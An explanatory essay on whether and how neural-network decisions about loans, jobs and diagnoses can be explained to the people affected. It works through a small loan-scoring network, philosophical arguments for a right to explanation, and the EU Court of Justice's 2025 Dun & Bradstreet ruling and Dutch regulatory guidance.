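# Explaining neural-network decisions that affect people, and whether some learned systems cannot be explained

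## How a neural network decides about a person

A neural network is a computer model that turns a list of numbers into an output through layers of small sums. Training on past examples, rather than a programmer, sets the constants in those sums. Banks, employers, hospitals and public agencies use such models, alongside simpler ones, to help decide who gets a loan, a job, a treatment or a benefit. The people affected often ask for the reasons behind a decision. These can be hard to find, because an engineer can print out every number inside a network and still be unable to explain one refusal. Computer scientists, lawyers and philosophers disagree about what a good explanation would be, and some doubt that there always is one.

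*The ethics of artificial intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2014) gives an early hypothetical example of the problem. A bank uses an algorithm to recommend mortgage applications for approval, and a rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination. The bank replies that this is impossible because the algorithm receives no data on race, which was part of the bank's reason for adopting it. Yet the approval rate for black applicants keeps falling. When the bank tests the algorithm on ten real applicants whom a separate panel of human judges considers about equally qualified, it accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones.

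Bostrom and Yudkowsky write that if the bank's algorithm is a complicated neural network, it may be nearly impossible to find out why, or even how, it separates applicants by race. A decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of simple questions, is much easier to inspect. An auditor might discover that the tree uses the addresses of applicants who were born or once lived in very poor areas. Address would stand in for race, even though nobody at the bank intended it.

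The case is invented, so it is not evidence of how often banks do this, but it shows the difference between detecting a problem and knowing its cause. With well over ten applicants, the test could establish that the algorithm disadvantages black applicants, without any access to how the algorithm works inside. It could not establish why, so the bank would not know what to repair.

### Weights, layers and training

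A neural network is built from units. Each unit multiplies each of its input numbers by a constant, called a weight, adds the products and one further constant, and passes the total through a simple function. A common choice is ReLU, which returns the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Units that take the same inputs form a layer, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Units between the original input and the final output are called hidden units.

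Without the bend in ReLU at zero, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum, in which an extra euro of debt has the same effect for every applicant.

Suppose a lender knows two things about each applicant, income and debt, both in tens of thousands of euros. These are the network's input factors. It has two hidden units and computes a score like this:

score = ReLU(income − debt) − 2 × ReLU(debt − 1)

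One hidden unit computes the surplus, which is how far income exceeds debt. The other computes the excess debt, which is how far debt exceeds 10,000 euros. The output score is the surplus minus twice the excess debt, and the lender approves anyone with a score of 2 or more.

Suppose an applicant has an income of 40,000 euros and a debt of 30,000, so her income input is 4 and her debt input is 3. The surplus unit gives 4 − 3 = 1, and the excess-debt unit gives 3 − 1 = 2. Her score is 1 − 2 × 2 = −3, and the lender refuses her. If she had owed only 10,000 euros, the hidden units would have given 3 and 0, her score would have been 3, and she would have got the loan.

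A person can work out by hand how the network treats every applicant. For an applicant whose debt is above 1 and whose income is above the debt, the formula simplifies to income − 3 × debt + 2, which reaches 2 exactly when income is at least three times debt. With a debt of 1 or less, the excess-debt unit gives 0, and the applicant needs an income at least 2 above the debt. Applicants who owe more than they earn never score above 0. In euros, applicants with up to 10,000 of debt must earn at least 20,000 more than they owe, and those with more debt must earn at least three times what they owe. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa et al., 2026) calls a model "simulatable" if a person can reasonably inspect it as a whole and calculate its output for a given input. The loan network easily meets this definition because it contains nine constants (four weights and two added constants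 in the hidden layer, two weights and one added constant at the output), a few of which are zero.

Real networks get their constants from training. Training starts with arbitrary values, runs a past case through the network, compares the output with what happened, and shifts every constant slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this with case after case, often millions of times.

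One such step is easy to follow in the loan network. Say the lender's records contain a borrower with income 4 and debt 3 who paid everything back, so the score of −3 was too low. Changing the output weight on excess debt from −2 to −1.9 would lift the score to −2.8. Changing the weight on debt inside the excess-debt unit from 1 to 0.9 would lift it to −2.4. The most effective change of this size is to the weight on income inside the excess-debt unit, which was zero. Moving it to −0.1 would lift the score to −2.2. Training methods calculate together how much each constant affects the score, and usually move the constants with larger effects further.

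After that single step, the excess-debt unit measures a blend of debt and income that has no everyday name. A hidden unit ends up computing whatever helped to reduce error on the past cases, and the quantities a network learns to compute this way are its learned representations. Zednik (2019) points out in *Solving the Black Box Problem* that developers choose the type of network, the training method and the data, but typically not the values of the weights, so they do not wholly determine how the network solves its problem. He adds that many large networks learn representations of quite abstract properties that do not map neatly onto individual weights. A person looking for "excess debt" in a trained network might find it spread over hundreds of units, or might not find it.

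### From nine constants to millions

Larger networks do the same kind of arithmetic, but with too many steps for anyone to work through by hand. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that the digital bank Nubank uses in credit decisions for over 100 million customers. The team built versions with about 24 million and 330 million weights. The main input is a customer's transaction history, with each transaction broken into codes for whether money came in or went out, the size band, the date and the wording of the description. In training, the model first learned to predict the next item in such histories. It then learned, from 203 million records, to predict whether a customer would be 65 days late with a payment six months later.

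The larger version condenses a customer's history into 1,024 numbers, and a further network combines them with conventional factors such as credit-bureau scores. Nobody specified what any of the 1,024 numbers should stand for. Before this model, the bank had relied on factors that its staff had built from the transactions, such as average spending over a given period. Those factors had names. Many became redundant once the network was in place, and Braithwaite and colleagues report that the bank could drop 90 per cent of the redundant ones with no loss in performance. The network also ranked customers by risk 1.25 per cent better, on a standard measure, than the bank's previous model. That may sound slight, but the team puts it at three times the gain from a typical successful upgrade. (These are the bank's own figures for its own product.)

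When such a model turns down a customer, every step of the calculation can be inspected. But at one multiplication a second, going once through 330 million weights would take over ten years, and the network uses most of them again for each item in the history. The customer would end up with a very long list of unlabeled numbers. Much of the difficulty comes from size alone, which is also a problem outside neural networks. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) points out that a person can't work through even a linear model, which is a plain weighted sum, once it has enough inputs.

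Nubank is unusual among lenders. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports on workshops that European banking supervisors held with 13 banks. Those banks mainly used models built from decision trees for credit scoring, and used neural networks mainly to detect fraud. The sample is small, and the supervisors warn against generalising from it, but there is a technical reason to expect the pattern. According to *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a decade of comparisons shows that large collections of decision trees beat neural networks on the usual credit-scoring data, where each applicant is one row of prepared factors. Neural networks are more useful on raw data such as transaction histories, and the networks built for such data are growing. *CADENCE* (2026) describes PRAGMA, a family of banking models with between 10 million and 1 billion weights,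 trained on 24 billion events from 26 million users and adapted to credit scoring among other tasks. PRAGMA's published results come from offline tests, not live lending.

### What people are asking when they ask why

A refused applicant who asks "why?" may be asking any of three questions. She may want to know why the lender made this decision. For the applicant with income 4 and debt 3, the answer is that her surplus added one point and her excess debt subtracted four. She may want to know how the model works in general, which is that applicants must earn at least three times what they owe. Or she may want to know whether the lender is justified in using the model. The formula doesn't show this, so someone would have to find out whether people who earn less than three times their debt default more often, whether the law permits the rule, and whether it is fair to the people it excludes.

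Researchers have long distinguished explaining one decision from explaining a whole model. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) calls these outcome explanation and model explanation and treats them as separate technical problems. An answer to one can mislead about the other. Excess debt might be the largest influence on scores across all of the lender's customers but play no part in the score of an applicant who owes 5,000 euros. Conversely, the refused applicant could learn that excess debt lowered her score by four points and still not know that her first 10,000 euros of debt lowered it much less per euro than the rest.

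Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, distinguishes the internal logic of a credit-scoring system from the external reasons, grounded in law, procedure and social norms, that could justify a decision. Robodebt, an automated Australian government scheme, raised debts against welfare recipients by averaging their incomes. That rule is easy to explain, but as *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) observes, explaining it revealed that the system was applying rules it should not have been applying. A clear explanation can therefore accompany an unjustified use. Whether a use can be justified when no one can explain the model is much more contested.

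Who is asking also matters. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) argue in *Interpretable to Whom?* that we should ask to whom a system is interpretable. They distinguish six roles around a system, including its developers and the people whose data was used to train it. Most of the argument about decisions like this one concerns three of these roles: the affected person, the decision-maker and the auditor.

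The affected person usually wants to challenge the decision in her own case or learn what she could do to get a better one. Zednik holds that she needs an answer about the world, such as her income and the risk that goes with it, and need not know how the software represents and manipulates those things. One reason he gives is that she owns her personal data, while the company owns the data structures and processes. His view seems right for the applicant with income 4 and debt 3, but it works less well for the mortgage applicant. If the bank told him that his address had counted against him, he would have a true answer about the world but still not see the racial pattern, which appears only when someone compares many applicants.

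The decision-maker needs to know whether the output is a sound basis for acting. In a bank, this may involve two sets of people. Tomsett and colleagues note that senior staff decide how the lender will use the scores, while the employee at the counter just passes on the result. Either may have to judge whether to trust a score for an unusual applicant, such as one whose income has dropped for a few months. Decision-makers also have a reason to keep explanations from applicants, since people who understand the system may game it. An applicant who knew the loan network's rule, for example, could get a relative to take over part of her debt for the week of the application.

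An auditor, such as a regulator, ombudsman or investigator, examines many decisions to learn how the model works and whether its use is legitimate. Auditors want to alter the details of a case and see how the output changes. Tomsett and colleagues point out that, for a past decision, this requires a system that still responds as it did at the time, and that any new explanation from the lender should match the one it would have given then. This would be very difficult if the model kept training after each new loan, which none of the 13 European banks allowed. Roles can also shift during a dispute. A defendant's lawyers take on the auditor's role when they scrutinise an algorithm's part in a bail decision, and the mortgage applicant's lawyers would have to do the same.

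The ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), which collects what 13 banks reported about themselves, found no shared understanding of what explainability means. Most of the banks said they could explain in detail how their systems reach decisions, while some could name the risk factors behind an output but could not describe the detailed process. AI models generally supported human decisions on credit, although decisions on small retail loans were sometimes automatic. The banks also differed over what it means to keep a human involved, and in some cases the human only explained the credit decision to a customer who asked.

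## Why an affected person may be owed an explanation

A lender that can explain a refusal may still ask why it has to. Research on explainable AI, as Jongepier and Keymolen observe in *Explanation and agency*, is mostly about what explanations are and how to build them into systems, and much less about whether anyone should have a right to one. Some laws already grant such a right in certain cases, but whether they should, and what the right should contain, are moral questions that need a moral argument.

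Philosophers have mainly argued that people are owed an explanation because there are things they cannot do without one. Two cases help to test their arguments. The first is the applicant with an income of 40,000 euros and a debt of 30,000, whom the lender refused. In the second, a hospital's neural network reads a patient's scan and reports a tumour, which a biopsy later confirms. Nobody has made a mistake or treated the patient unfairly, so she has nothing to appeal against, but she too may want to know why the network reached its conclusion.

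### Planning around the rules

In 2009 Washington, D.C., introduced IMPACT, a model for identifying poorly performing schoolteachers, and used its scores in deciding whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to explain why. Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation*, compares their position with that of Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, whom the authorities arrest and execute without telling him the charge. K. cannot influence the rules, adjust his conduct to them or get a mistake corrected. Vredenburgh calls the ability to do these things informed self-advocacy and bases a right to explanation on it.

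She takes a right to be a limit on what decision-makers may do, and accepts that any such limit needs justifying. To be justified, it must protect a weighty and widespread interest that is under threat, and do so better than the alternatives, without imposing burdens that anyone could reasonably reject.

She argues that the interest is weighty in hierarchies that people cannot realistically avoid, either because the institution can coerce them or because it distributes something they need, such as credit. The people at the top set the rules and apply them with some discretion, while those who live under the rules know little about them. Punishment is legitimate only if people had the chance to obey the rules, and competition for scarce goods is fair only if everyone is about equally able to meet the criteria. Complicated models and trade secrets threaten both conditions.

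People may need evidence that something went wrong rather than an explanation. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013, and every employer turned him down. All the applications involved personality tests, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade. His father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint on that evidence alone, without any explanation from the employers.

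Vredenburgh replies that most people in Behm's position don't have a father who is a lawyer. Someone who learns that an employer rejected her over her credit score is unlikely to know that the employer treats the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that this is a doubtful use of it. She can't tell what to object to until someone explains why the employer considers the score relevant.

Vredenburgh therefore asks for two kinds of explanation, both general. To contest a decision or comment on a proposed rule, people need the rule and the main reasons for it. To plan, they need the rule and reliable knowledge of what causes the outcomes it rewards. The lender would tell the refused applicant that people who owe more than 10,000 euros must earn three times what they owe, and that those who earn less default more often (if they do). It would also tell her what tends to help borrowers repay,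 but it would not have to explain how her own score of −3 was calculated. Vredenburgh prefers facts about repayment to facts about the model partly because they discourage gaming, such as moving a debt to a relative for a week.

She considers the burden tolerable because a lender can keep using a complex model while explaining it through simpler rules, and because people should have free expert help. After Indiana automated its welfare applications, claimants denied for "failure to cooperate" could no longer phone a caseworker to find out which paper or signature was missing. A caseworker also sees many files and can notice patterns that a single claimant could not.

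The simpler rules can mislead people. Suppose the lender told applicants they must earn at least three times what they owe, but didn't mention its separate rule for small debts. Someone who earned 16,000 euros and owed 5,000 would expect a loan. The network would refuse her, because her income must exceed her debt by 20,000 euros and exceeds it by only 11,000. A short rule for a network with 330 million weights could mislead many more people.

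Vredenburgh accepts that some models may be explainable only through abstract and somewhat inaccurate rules. She concludes that, for high-stakes decisions about harms or entitlements, the right to explanation forbids opaque procedures that give people no chance to learn how to meet the rules. She is more lenient about benefits, as long as applicants are equally well placed. Since she discusses credit as an entitlement, a lender might have to give up a model that it could only summarise misleadingly.

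The patient has no rule to conform to, because a diagnosis is not something people try to qualify for. She does have an interest in choosing a treatment with her doctor that reflects her values, but for that she needs to know about the disease, the options and how certain the diagnosis is. She hardly needs to know how the network weighs the pixels of a scan. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that a general right of this kind is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted, and it seems poorly targeted for this patient. Vredenburgh's argument works best for people who must live by an institution's rules, so it applies better to loans, jobs and welfare than to diagnosis.

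### Being able to change the outcome

In *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, Vaassen (2022) imagines that every application for a government job goes through an algorithm called GOV-1. It selects candidates better than any team of people or rival program, and without objectionable bias. A rejected applicant can have another system reconsider her case, and the government takes responsibility for any mistakes. But nobody knows how GOV-1 weighs the answers to its questionnaire, so a student who wants a government career can't tell whether to work for higher grades or go abroad on an exchange, or whether it was a mistake to leave the student union for an extra mathematics course.

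Vaassen concludes that GOV-1 undermines her autonomy even though it has no other fault. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. People shape their lives partly by preparing for important decisions about them, so they need to be able to predict and influence those decisions.
2. To do that, they need to know which facts about themselves would change the result.
3. A system is opaque to someone to the extent that she is not in a position to grasp what causes its results.
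4. An opaque system that makes life-changing decisions therefore hides ways of influencing them, and leaves her less able to shape her life.

Vaassen defines opacity as a lack of causal knowledge, so it follows almost automatically that opacity reduces people's influence. The argument depends mostly on the claim about preparation, which is convincing for anything that takes years, such as a career or a mortgage.

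The argument also helps to settle how much to explain. On the account of causation that Vaassen uses, a factor explains a result if changing that factor, and leaving the other causes alone, would change the result or its probability. Such an explanation requires no knowledge of the system's internal structure. A rejected candidate would want to know, for example, that hardly anyone gets the job without a degree. Learning that her application switched on one numbered unit and switched off another would be useless to her, even though it was true. She also doesn't need to know about fragile correlations. For example, a Twitter handle without numerals might add 0.02 per cent to the chances of one small group of applicants and do nothing for anyone else.

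On this view, the refused loan applicant needs a route to recourse, meaning an action that would get her a better decision. The loan formula gives several. On her present income, she could pay off about 16,700 euros, bringing her debt down to 13,300. With her debt unchanged, she would have to earn 90,000 euros. Or she could earn 5,000 more and pay off 15,000. Which of these is easiest depends on circumstances the lender may not know about. Vaassen takes this problem from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, and infers that people need a range of realistic options, because the change an algorithm counts as smallest may be the hardest for a particular person. This information would also have helped the applicant more before she took on her debt.

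Vaassen wants people to know what causes the model's output, whereas Vredenburgh's causal explanations concern what causes repayment. If the network penalised a harmless habit, such as making many small transfers, an account of what helps people repay would not mention it. Unless the lender listed the habit among its rules, the network could keep refusing an applicant for a reason she never learned. Vaassen's kind of explanation would reveal the penalty, but it would also show everyone else how to raise their scores without becoming better borrowers.

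Vaassen acknowledges that explaining decisions has drawbacks. If students learned that GOV-1 favoured members of debate clubs, they would join for that reason alone, and membership would become a worse sign of skill in argument. Publishing the criteria could also help those who can afford to meet them, for example by attending an expensive private university. A duty to explain may also push experts to choose reasons that outsiders can follow over better ones. His argument therefore gives a reason to explain decisions, but other considerations can outweigh it.

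It gives the patient very little. She wants to influence her health, and knowing what makes tumours grow might help with that, but she has no reason to influence how the network reads her scan. If the hospital used a network to decide who gets a scarce treatment, her position would be much more like the loan applicant's.

### Making someone answer for a decision

An applicant may care more about whether the lender got this decision right than about her next application. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) are sceptical of many demands for transparency, but they agree that nobody can appeal against a decision without knowing its basis.

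The argument from accountability builds on this. Institutions with power over people should answer for their mistakes. Showing that a decision was mistaken requires comparing its grounds with the facts and the rules, so if nobody knows the grounds, errors go uncorrected. Vredenburgh adds that planning also depends on accountability, since it makes little sense to prepare for years if one uncorrected mistake can undo the effort.

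This argument supports telling the person the grounds for the individual decision. Suppose the refused applicant owes 10,000 euros and should have got the loan, but the lender's records wrongly show a debt of 30,000. From the general rule alone, she can tell something went wrong, because she satisfies it. If she also knows the lender counted a debt of 30,000 against her, she can see what went wrong and bring a bank statement. A route to recourse wouldn't help her, because following it would mean paying off money she doesn't owe.

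Sometimes people need to know only the general rule to correct a mistaken decision. Robodebt averaged incomes over the year, so someone who earned 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half would appear to have earned 1,000 a fortnight throughout. She might then seem to have claimed too much in benefits while she was out of work. Vredenburgh notes that once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct mistaken debts without a detailed explanation of their own notices. They could do this because the method was simple and they knew what they had earned and when. A customer could not redo the calculation of a neural network that takes her entire transaction history as input.

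Someone may be able to answer for a decision even when its grounds are unknown. GOV-1 is a partial example, since another system can reconsider the case and the government takes responsibility for errors. The bank in Bostrom and Yudkowsky's example could also detect a racial pattern from outcomes alone. But if a second system's decision differs from the first, the applicant still doesn't learn which one was wrong or whether the same thing will happen next time. Even if she gets the decision reversed, she will struggle to get whatever caused it fixed.

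Accountability matters to the patient even though the diagnosis was correct, because neither she nor her doctor can be sure of that on the day she hears it. Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025), in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, go further and argue that a doctor who relies on an opaque system doesn't know the diagnosis, because his belief could easily have been false even though he has evidence that the system is reliable. An explanation that pointed to a suspicious area of the scan would give him something to examine for himself. But the biopsy checks the diagnosis better than any explanation of the network could, and once the result is in, there is little reason left to explain the network's reading. Some philosophers think proven reliability is enough in medicine, even without an explanation.

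### Whether people do any better

A human loan officer's reasoning is also hard to discern. Zerilli and colleagues quote a researcher who claims that human decisions depend heavily on the first few seconds of a meeting and on how much the decision-maker likes the applicant, so a well-groomed person has a better chance of a loan than a dishevelled one. An officer who decided this way would probably cite income and debt if asked, and might sincerely believe that explanation.

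*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters, 2022) describes an experiment in which psychologists showed people two photographs and asked them to pick the more attractive face. By sleight of hand, the experimenter then gave them the photograph they had not picked and asked them to justify their choice. Most didn't notice the switch and gave sincere reasons for a choice they had never made.

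The resulting objection is that critics of opaque AI apply a double standard. In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill rejects this objection and sets out its two premises: opaque AI decision-makers are at least as transparent as human ones, and if they are, the concern that they should be more transparent is mistaken. Psychologists have suggested why people might apply such a standard without noticing. According to Young's (2022) report for the British Psychological Society, Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think people worry more about algorithms than about human decision-makers because they wrongly believe they understand how humans decide.

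Zerilli and colleagues draw a narrower conclusion than Hill's version does. They think people should have some right to an explanation, but not to an account of a model's internal workings. If someone asks why Mary stayed in on Saturday night, it is enough to say that she overspent last week and is saving for a home, without describing her neurons. They criticise a 2018 report in which a House of Lords committee held that, if neural networks can't produce thorough explanations, their use in decisions that substantially affect people's lives might have to be delayed. Zerilli and colleagues think this could keep valuable tools out of medicine, law and finance by holding them to a standard that doctors and judges don't meet either.

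The objection succeeds against a demand to disclose every weight. It is much weaker against the arguments from planning, autonomy and accountability, because they require telling the applicant about a rule, an option or a wrong figure in her file. Vaassen points out that his argument applies equally to a secretive committee of humans, so it involves no double standard. Even a committee that gives reasons would not always meet the standard his argument sets. It may systematically mark down candidates with foreign-sounding names without any member intending to, and a candidate who heard only the official reasons would not learn that her name had counted against her. If human decision-makers also fail to tell people what they need to know, that is a reason to expect more of both humans and automated systems.

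Others defend a double standard outright, as Günther and Kasirzadeh do for two kinds of situation in *Algorithmic and human decision making*. One reason for a double standard is the scale and uniformity of automated decisions. A loan officer who dislikes untidy people can harm only the applicants who come to him, and they can try another officer. A mistaken pattern in a model like Nubank's could affect all of the bank's customers in the same way. If every lender used the same model, a refused applicant would have nowhere else to go. Conversely, Vredenburgh argues that if a government required banks to use several credit-scoring models, a personalised explanation of any one of them would matter less.

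Uniformity also makes some checks easier. An officer's prejudices may vary with his mood, but an auditor can rerun a fixed network with one detail changed and compare the results. A correction to the network then reaches every customer at once. Scale therefore increases both the harm of leaving a model unexplained and the benefit of explaining it. This justifies a higher standard of explanation for a widely used model than for one loan officer, although it is a clearer reason to explain the model as a whole than to explain every decision.

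Another reply, which Peters summarises, comes from the philosopher Maclure, who argues that institutions surround human decision-makers with norms and checks that can make up for the limits of a single mind. A judge's reasoning, for instance, has to satisfy other judges. A lender could put similar checks around a model, so how far this reply separates people from machines depends on what checks the lender actually uses.

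### Whether a stated reason binds anyone

Peters accepts that people may be wrong about why they made a decision, but argues that giving a reason also changes what they do next. A recruiter who says she rejected someone for lack of work experience, and then treats inexperience as unimportant, will face criticism for being inconsistent. People learn to avoid this criticism by acting consistently with the reasons they have given.

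Later experiments offer some support. People who had defended the wrong photograph tended to pick it when they chose again between the same two faces. In another study, researchers told people who had approved a policy statement that they had approved the opposite claim. Many accepted this and argued for a view they had not held. The new attitude was still there a week later, especially among those who had given reasons for it.

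A program that explains a neural network's decisions after the fact does not influence how the network makes later ones. Peters imagines a model that predicts reoffending and uses ethnicity as a key factor. The explanation program outputs age as the reason, because age correlates with ethnicity in the records. That explanation will stay false unless a programmer notices, whereas a human official who gave age as the reason would tend to start using age.

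A person who is refused a loan may use the explanation to plan her next application. Suppose a loan officer turns her down because of her clothes but tells her that her debt is too high. If she returns with a smaller debt, he will find it awkward to refuse her again. But if an explanation program wrongly attributes a neural network's refusal to her debt, she may pay off 16,700 euros and be refused again.

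The officer's commitment is much less useful for accountability, because it cannot change his reason for refusing her the first time and may even hide that reason. The evidence is also incomplete. Peters knows of no study comparing how well human and machine explanations predict later decisions. He infers that people mostly keep to their stated reasons partly from how seldom others accuse them of inconsistency. In lending, such accusations might be rare only because applicants never see each other's files. His claim is more plausible in medicine and the courts, where colleagues check one another's work.

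Peters also compares only a single person with a single system, which leaves out the lender. A lender can promise a loan to anyone who meets its stated conditions, and overrule the network whenever its output conflicts with that promise. The applicant would then have a reason she could rely on, even though the network cannot make commitments.

### What the affected person must be able to do

These purposes require explanations that are true and that the person can understand, if necessary with free help. How many of them matter depends on the decision: the patient mainly needs to be able to check her diagnosis with her doctor, while the loan applicant has a use for all of them. An adequate explanation should let the affected person:

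- learn the rule early enough to plan around it;
- find a realistic way to get a better decision, preferably with several options to choose from;
- check the facts and grounds of her own decision, and identify a mistake if there is one;
- judge whether the reasons for the rule are good ones, and object if they are not;
- rely on the stated grounds when she applies again, and hold the decision-maker to them.

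## What the law accepts as an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, gives people a legal right to an explanation if software alone refuses them credit. Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and affect people legally or in a similarly significant way. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person give their point of view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

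Articles 13 and 14 require the company to tell people about such decisions on its own initiative, and Article 15 requires it to answer anyone who asks. All three entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The word "explanation" appears only in the GDPR's preamble, which isn't binding by itself, so lawyers argued for years about whether a right to an explanation existed. The Court of Justice, which has the final word on EU law, settled the argument in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025.

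### A phone contract for ten euros a month

An Austrian customer, whom the judgment calls CK, wanted a mobile phone contract for 10 euros a month. The operator turned her down because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling her anything more.

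The company had sent CK a score and said that it gave "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data about her. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that she could not work out from this how the company had forecast her behaviour. It ruled that the company had infringed the GDPR, or had at least failed to give a good enough reason for not explaining more. The ruling became final, and CK asked Vienna's city council to enforce it. The council refused on the ground that the company had done enough, although the company had told her nothing new since the ruling.

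CK sued again, and the Administrative Court in Vienna had to decide exactly what the company was required to tell her. The judges saw clear signs that what it had already told her was false. According to the information CK had received, her credit standing was very good, but the assessment behind the refusal had rated her as unable to pay even 10 euros a month.

The Vienna court appointed an expert, who listed what CK would need:

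- the personal data behind each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula for the score;
- the value that the company had given her on each factor;
- the ranges within which different data would receive the same value.

The expert also said the company should give CK a list of the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and the six months after hers, so that she could check this information. The Vienna court thought the right would be useless without some way of checking, since any company could send people incorrect information. In 2022 it asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR required.

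### The ruling

The Court of Justice held that Article 15 of the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism works and of the result in their own case. Its reasoning resembles the philosophers' argument from accountability. The GDPR lets people comment on an automated decision and contest it, and the Court considered that these rights could not fully protect anyone who did not first understand the reasons for the decision.

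The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. A program that cites age when the model relied on ethnicity, as in Peters's example, describes a procedure the model did not actually apply. The Court treated CK's contradictory account similarly. If the real assessment differed from the "equal weighting" result, Dun & Bradstreet must explain how it reached the real one.

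A company can't comply by sending a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The Court held that a system's complexity does not relieve a company of the duty to explain.

For an assessment like CK's, the Court suggested that the Vienna judges could accept a simpler explanation, in which the company tells her to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. In the loan example, the lender could tell the refused applicant that it looked at her income and her debt, and that she would have got the loan with a debt of 13,300 euros or an income of 90,000. Vaassen wants rejected candidates to have causal information of this kind. If the lender sent her only the network's formula, it would probably still be in breach because few applicants could read the formula, even though she could in principle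 use it to recalculate her score exactly.

The Court did not say that such a statement is always enough. It left that decision to the Vienna court, and the Court of Justice's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says only that this information "could in particular be appropriate". The company still has to describe its procedure clearly enough for the person to understand which of her data it used. People can check whether those data are correct through a separate, general right to see the data a company holds on them. That right would help an applicant whose file wrongly shows a debt of 30,000 euros more than any explanation would.

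### Scores from another company

The phone operator refused CK, but Dun & Bradstreet calculated her score, so each company could have said the other owed her the explanation. The Court had mostly settled this question in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that the banks made the decisions. The Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if another company draws strongly on it in agreeing to or refusing a contract. Otherwise only the bank would owe an explanation, and it couldn't give one because only the agency knew how the score was calculated.

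Many credit refusals may still fall outside Article 22, since the 13 banks in the European supervisors' workshops mostly left credit decisions to people. The SCHUFA ruling covers a bank that relies heavily on an outside score. It is less clear whether Article 22 applies when an employee signs off the output of the bank's own model. A lender could try to avoid the duty to explain by having a clerk approve the model's output, and whether this worked would depend on how much the clerk really decided.

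### Trade secrets

Austrian law favoured Dun & Bradstreet because, as a rule, it denied people access to their data if this would compromise a company's business secrets. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exclusion, because someone has to weigh the interests in each case.

The Court also ruled that a company must hand the material to the data protection authority or a court if it believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data. The authority or court then decides whether the affected person may see all or only part of it, but protecting the secret should not leave the person with no information.

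In the loan example, a judge could read the formula, confirm that the lender had applied it, and let the lender tell the applicant only which changes would have got her the loan. This protects the lender's secret reasonably well, but the applicant has to trust the judge's check, and few people would go to court over a small loan.

### The Dutch scale from readable to opaque

On 21 April 2026, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, opened a public consultation on draft guidance for how companies should meet these duties. According to the trade news site PPC Land (2026), the 31-page draft requires two explanations. Companies should normally give people a general explanation before any decision, for example in a privacy statement. They must also explain an individual decision on request, in principle within a month.

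The individual explanation would have to contain more than the Court suggested for CK. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), it should cover the personal data that influenced the decision, the weight of each factor in this decision, the steps the algorithm took (including intermediate scores) and how the data relate to the outcome. The refused loan applicant would learn how many points her surplus and her excess debt had contributed.

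The authority also wants plain language. One of its bad examples tells an applicant that he cannot have a loan because he scored high on "FEAT_1_V.0.1". The better version says that the amount he asked for had the most influence on the refusal. Companies should also avoid "may", "could" and "possibly", which an Amsterdam court found too unclear. The explanation should start with a short overview, with more detail for those who click through.

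Whether a company can provide all this depends on its model, and the draft places models on a scale. At one end are "insightful" models, such as short lists of rules and small decision trees. The authority's example is a formula for house prices in Groningen: 100,000 euros plus 5,000 for each square metre. Three properties make such a model easy to explain:

- a change in the input produces a proportionate change in the output;
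- the output always moves in the same direction as the input rises;
- few factors interact.

The loan network has the last two properties, because a higher income never lowers the score, a higher debt never raises it, and there are only two factors. It lacks the first, because an extra 10,000 euros of debt lowers an applicant's score by one point while her debt is small and by three points once it passes 10,000 euros (as long as she still earns more than she owes). People can still follow it, so a model is not at the far end of the scale just because it is a neural network.

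Large rule systems, large decision trees and some machine-learned models, including some neural networks, fall in the middle. Companies can make these partly transparent with programs that estimate how much each factor contributed to a decision or find changes that would have reversed it. But the authority cites an interdisciplinary study that found that no available technique yet explains a decision completely enough for the affected person to control it, so companies may have to add more information.

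Opaque models are the hardest to explain. They often use many factors, and an increase in one factor may raise the output in some cases and lower it in others. The authority sees no technique that explains them well enough for automated decisions, and tells companies to find out whether they can meet their duty to explain before they deploy such a model. Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on guidance addressing the right to explanation* (2026) gives large neural networks as the example and says that organisations using them for such decisions are unlikely to comply with the GDPR.

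This position, if the authority keeps it, would come close to banning large neural networks from making significant decisions about people on their own. The Court's ruling may not require this. A bank can lower the debt in a customer's file, run the file through even a very large network, and report whether the result changes. The Court thought this kind of information might be enough for CK. But it also required an explanation of the principles actually applied, and a few altered cases may reveal very little about those when a network reads thousands of transactions. Under both texts, complexity is no excuse for failing to explain a decision, but neither settles whether a company with an opaque model can explain it in part or has to replace it.

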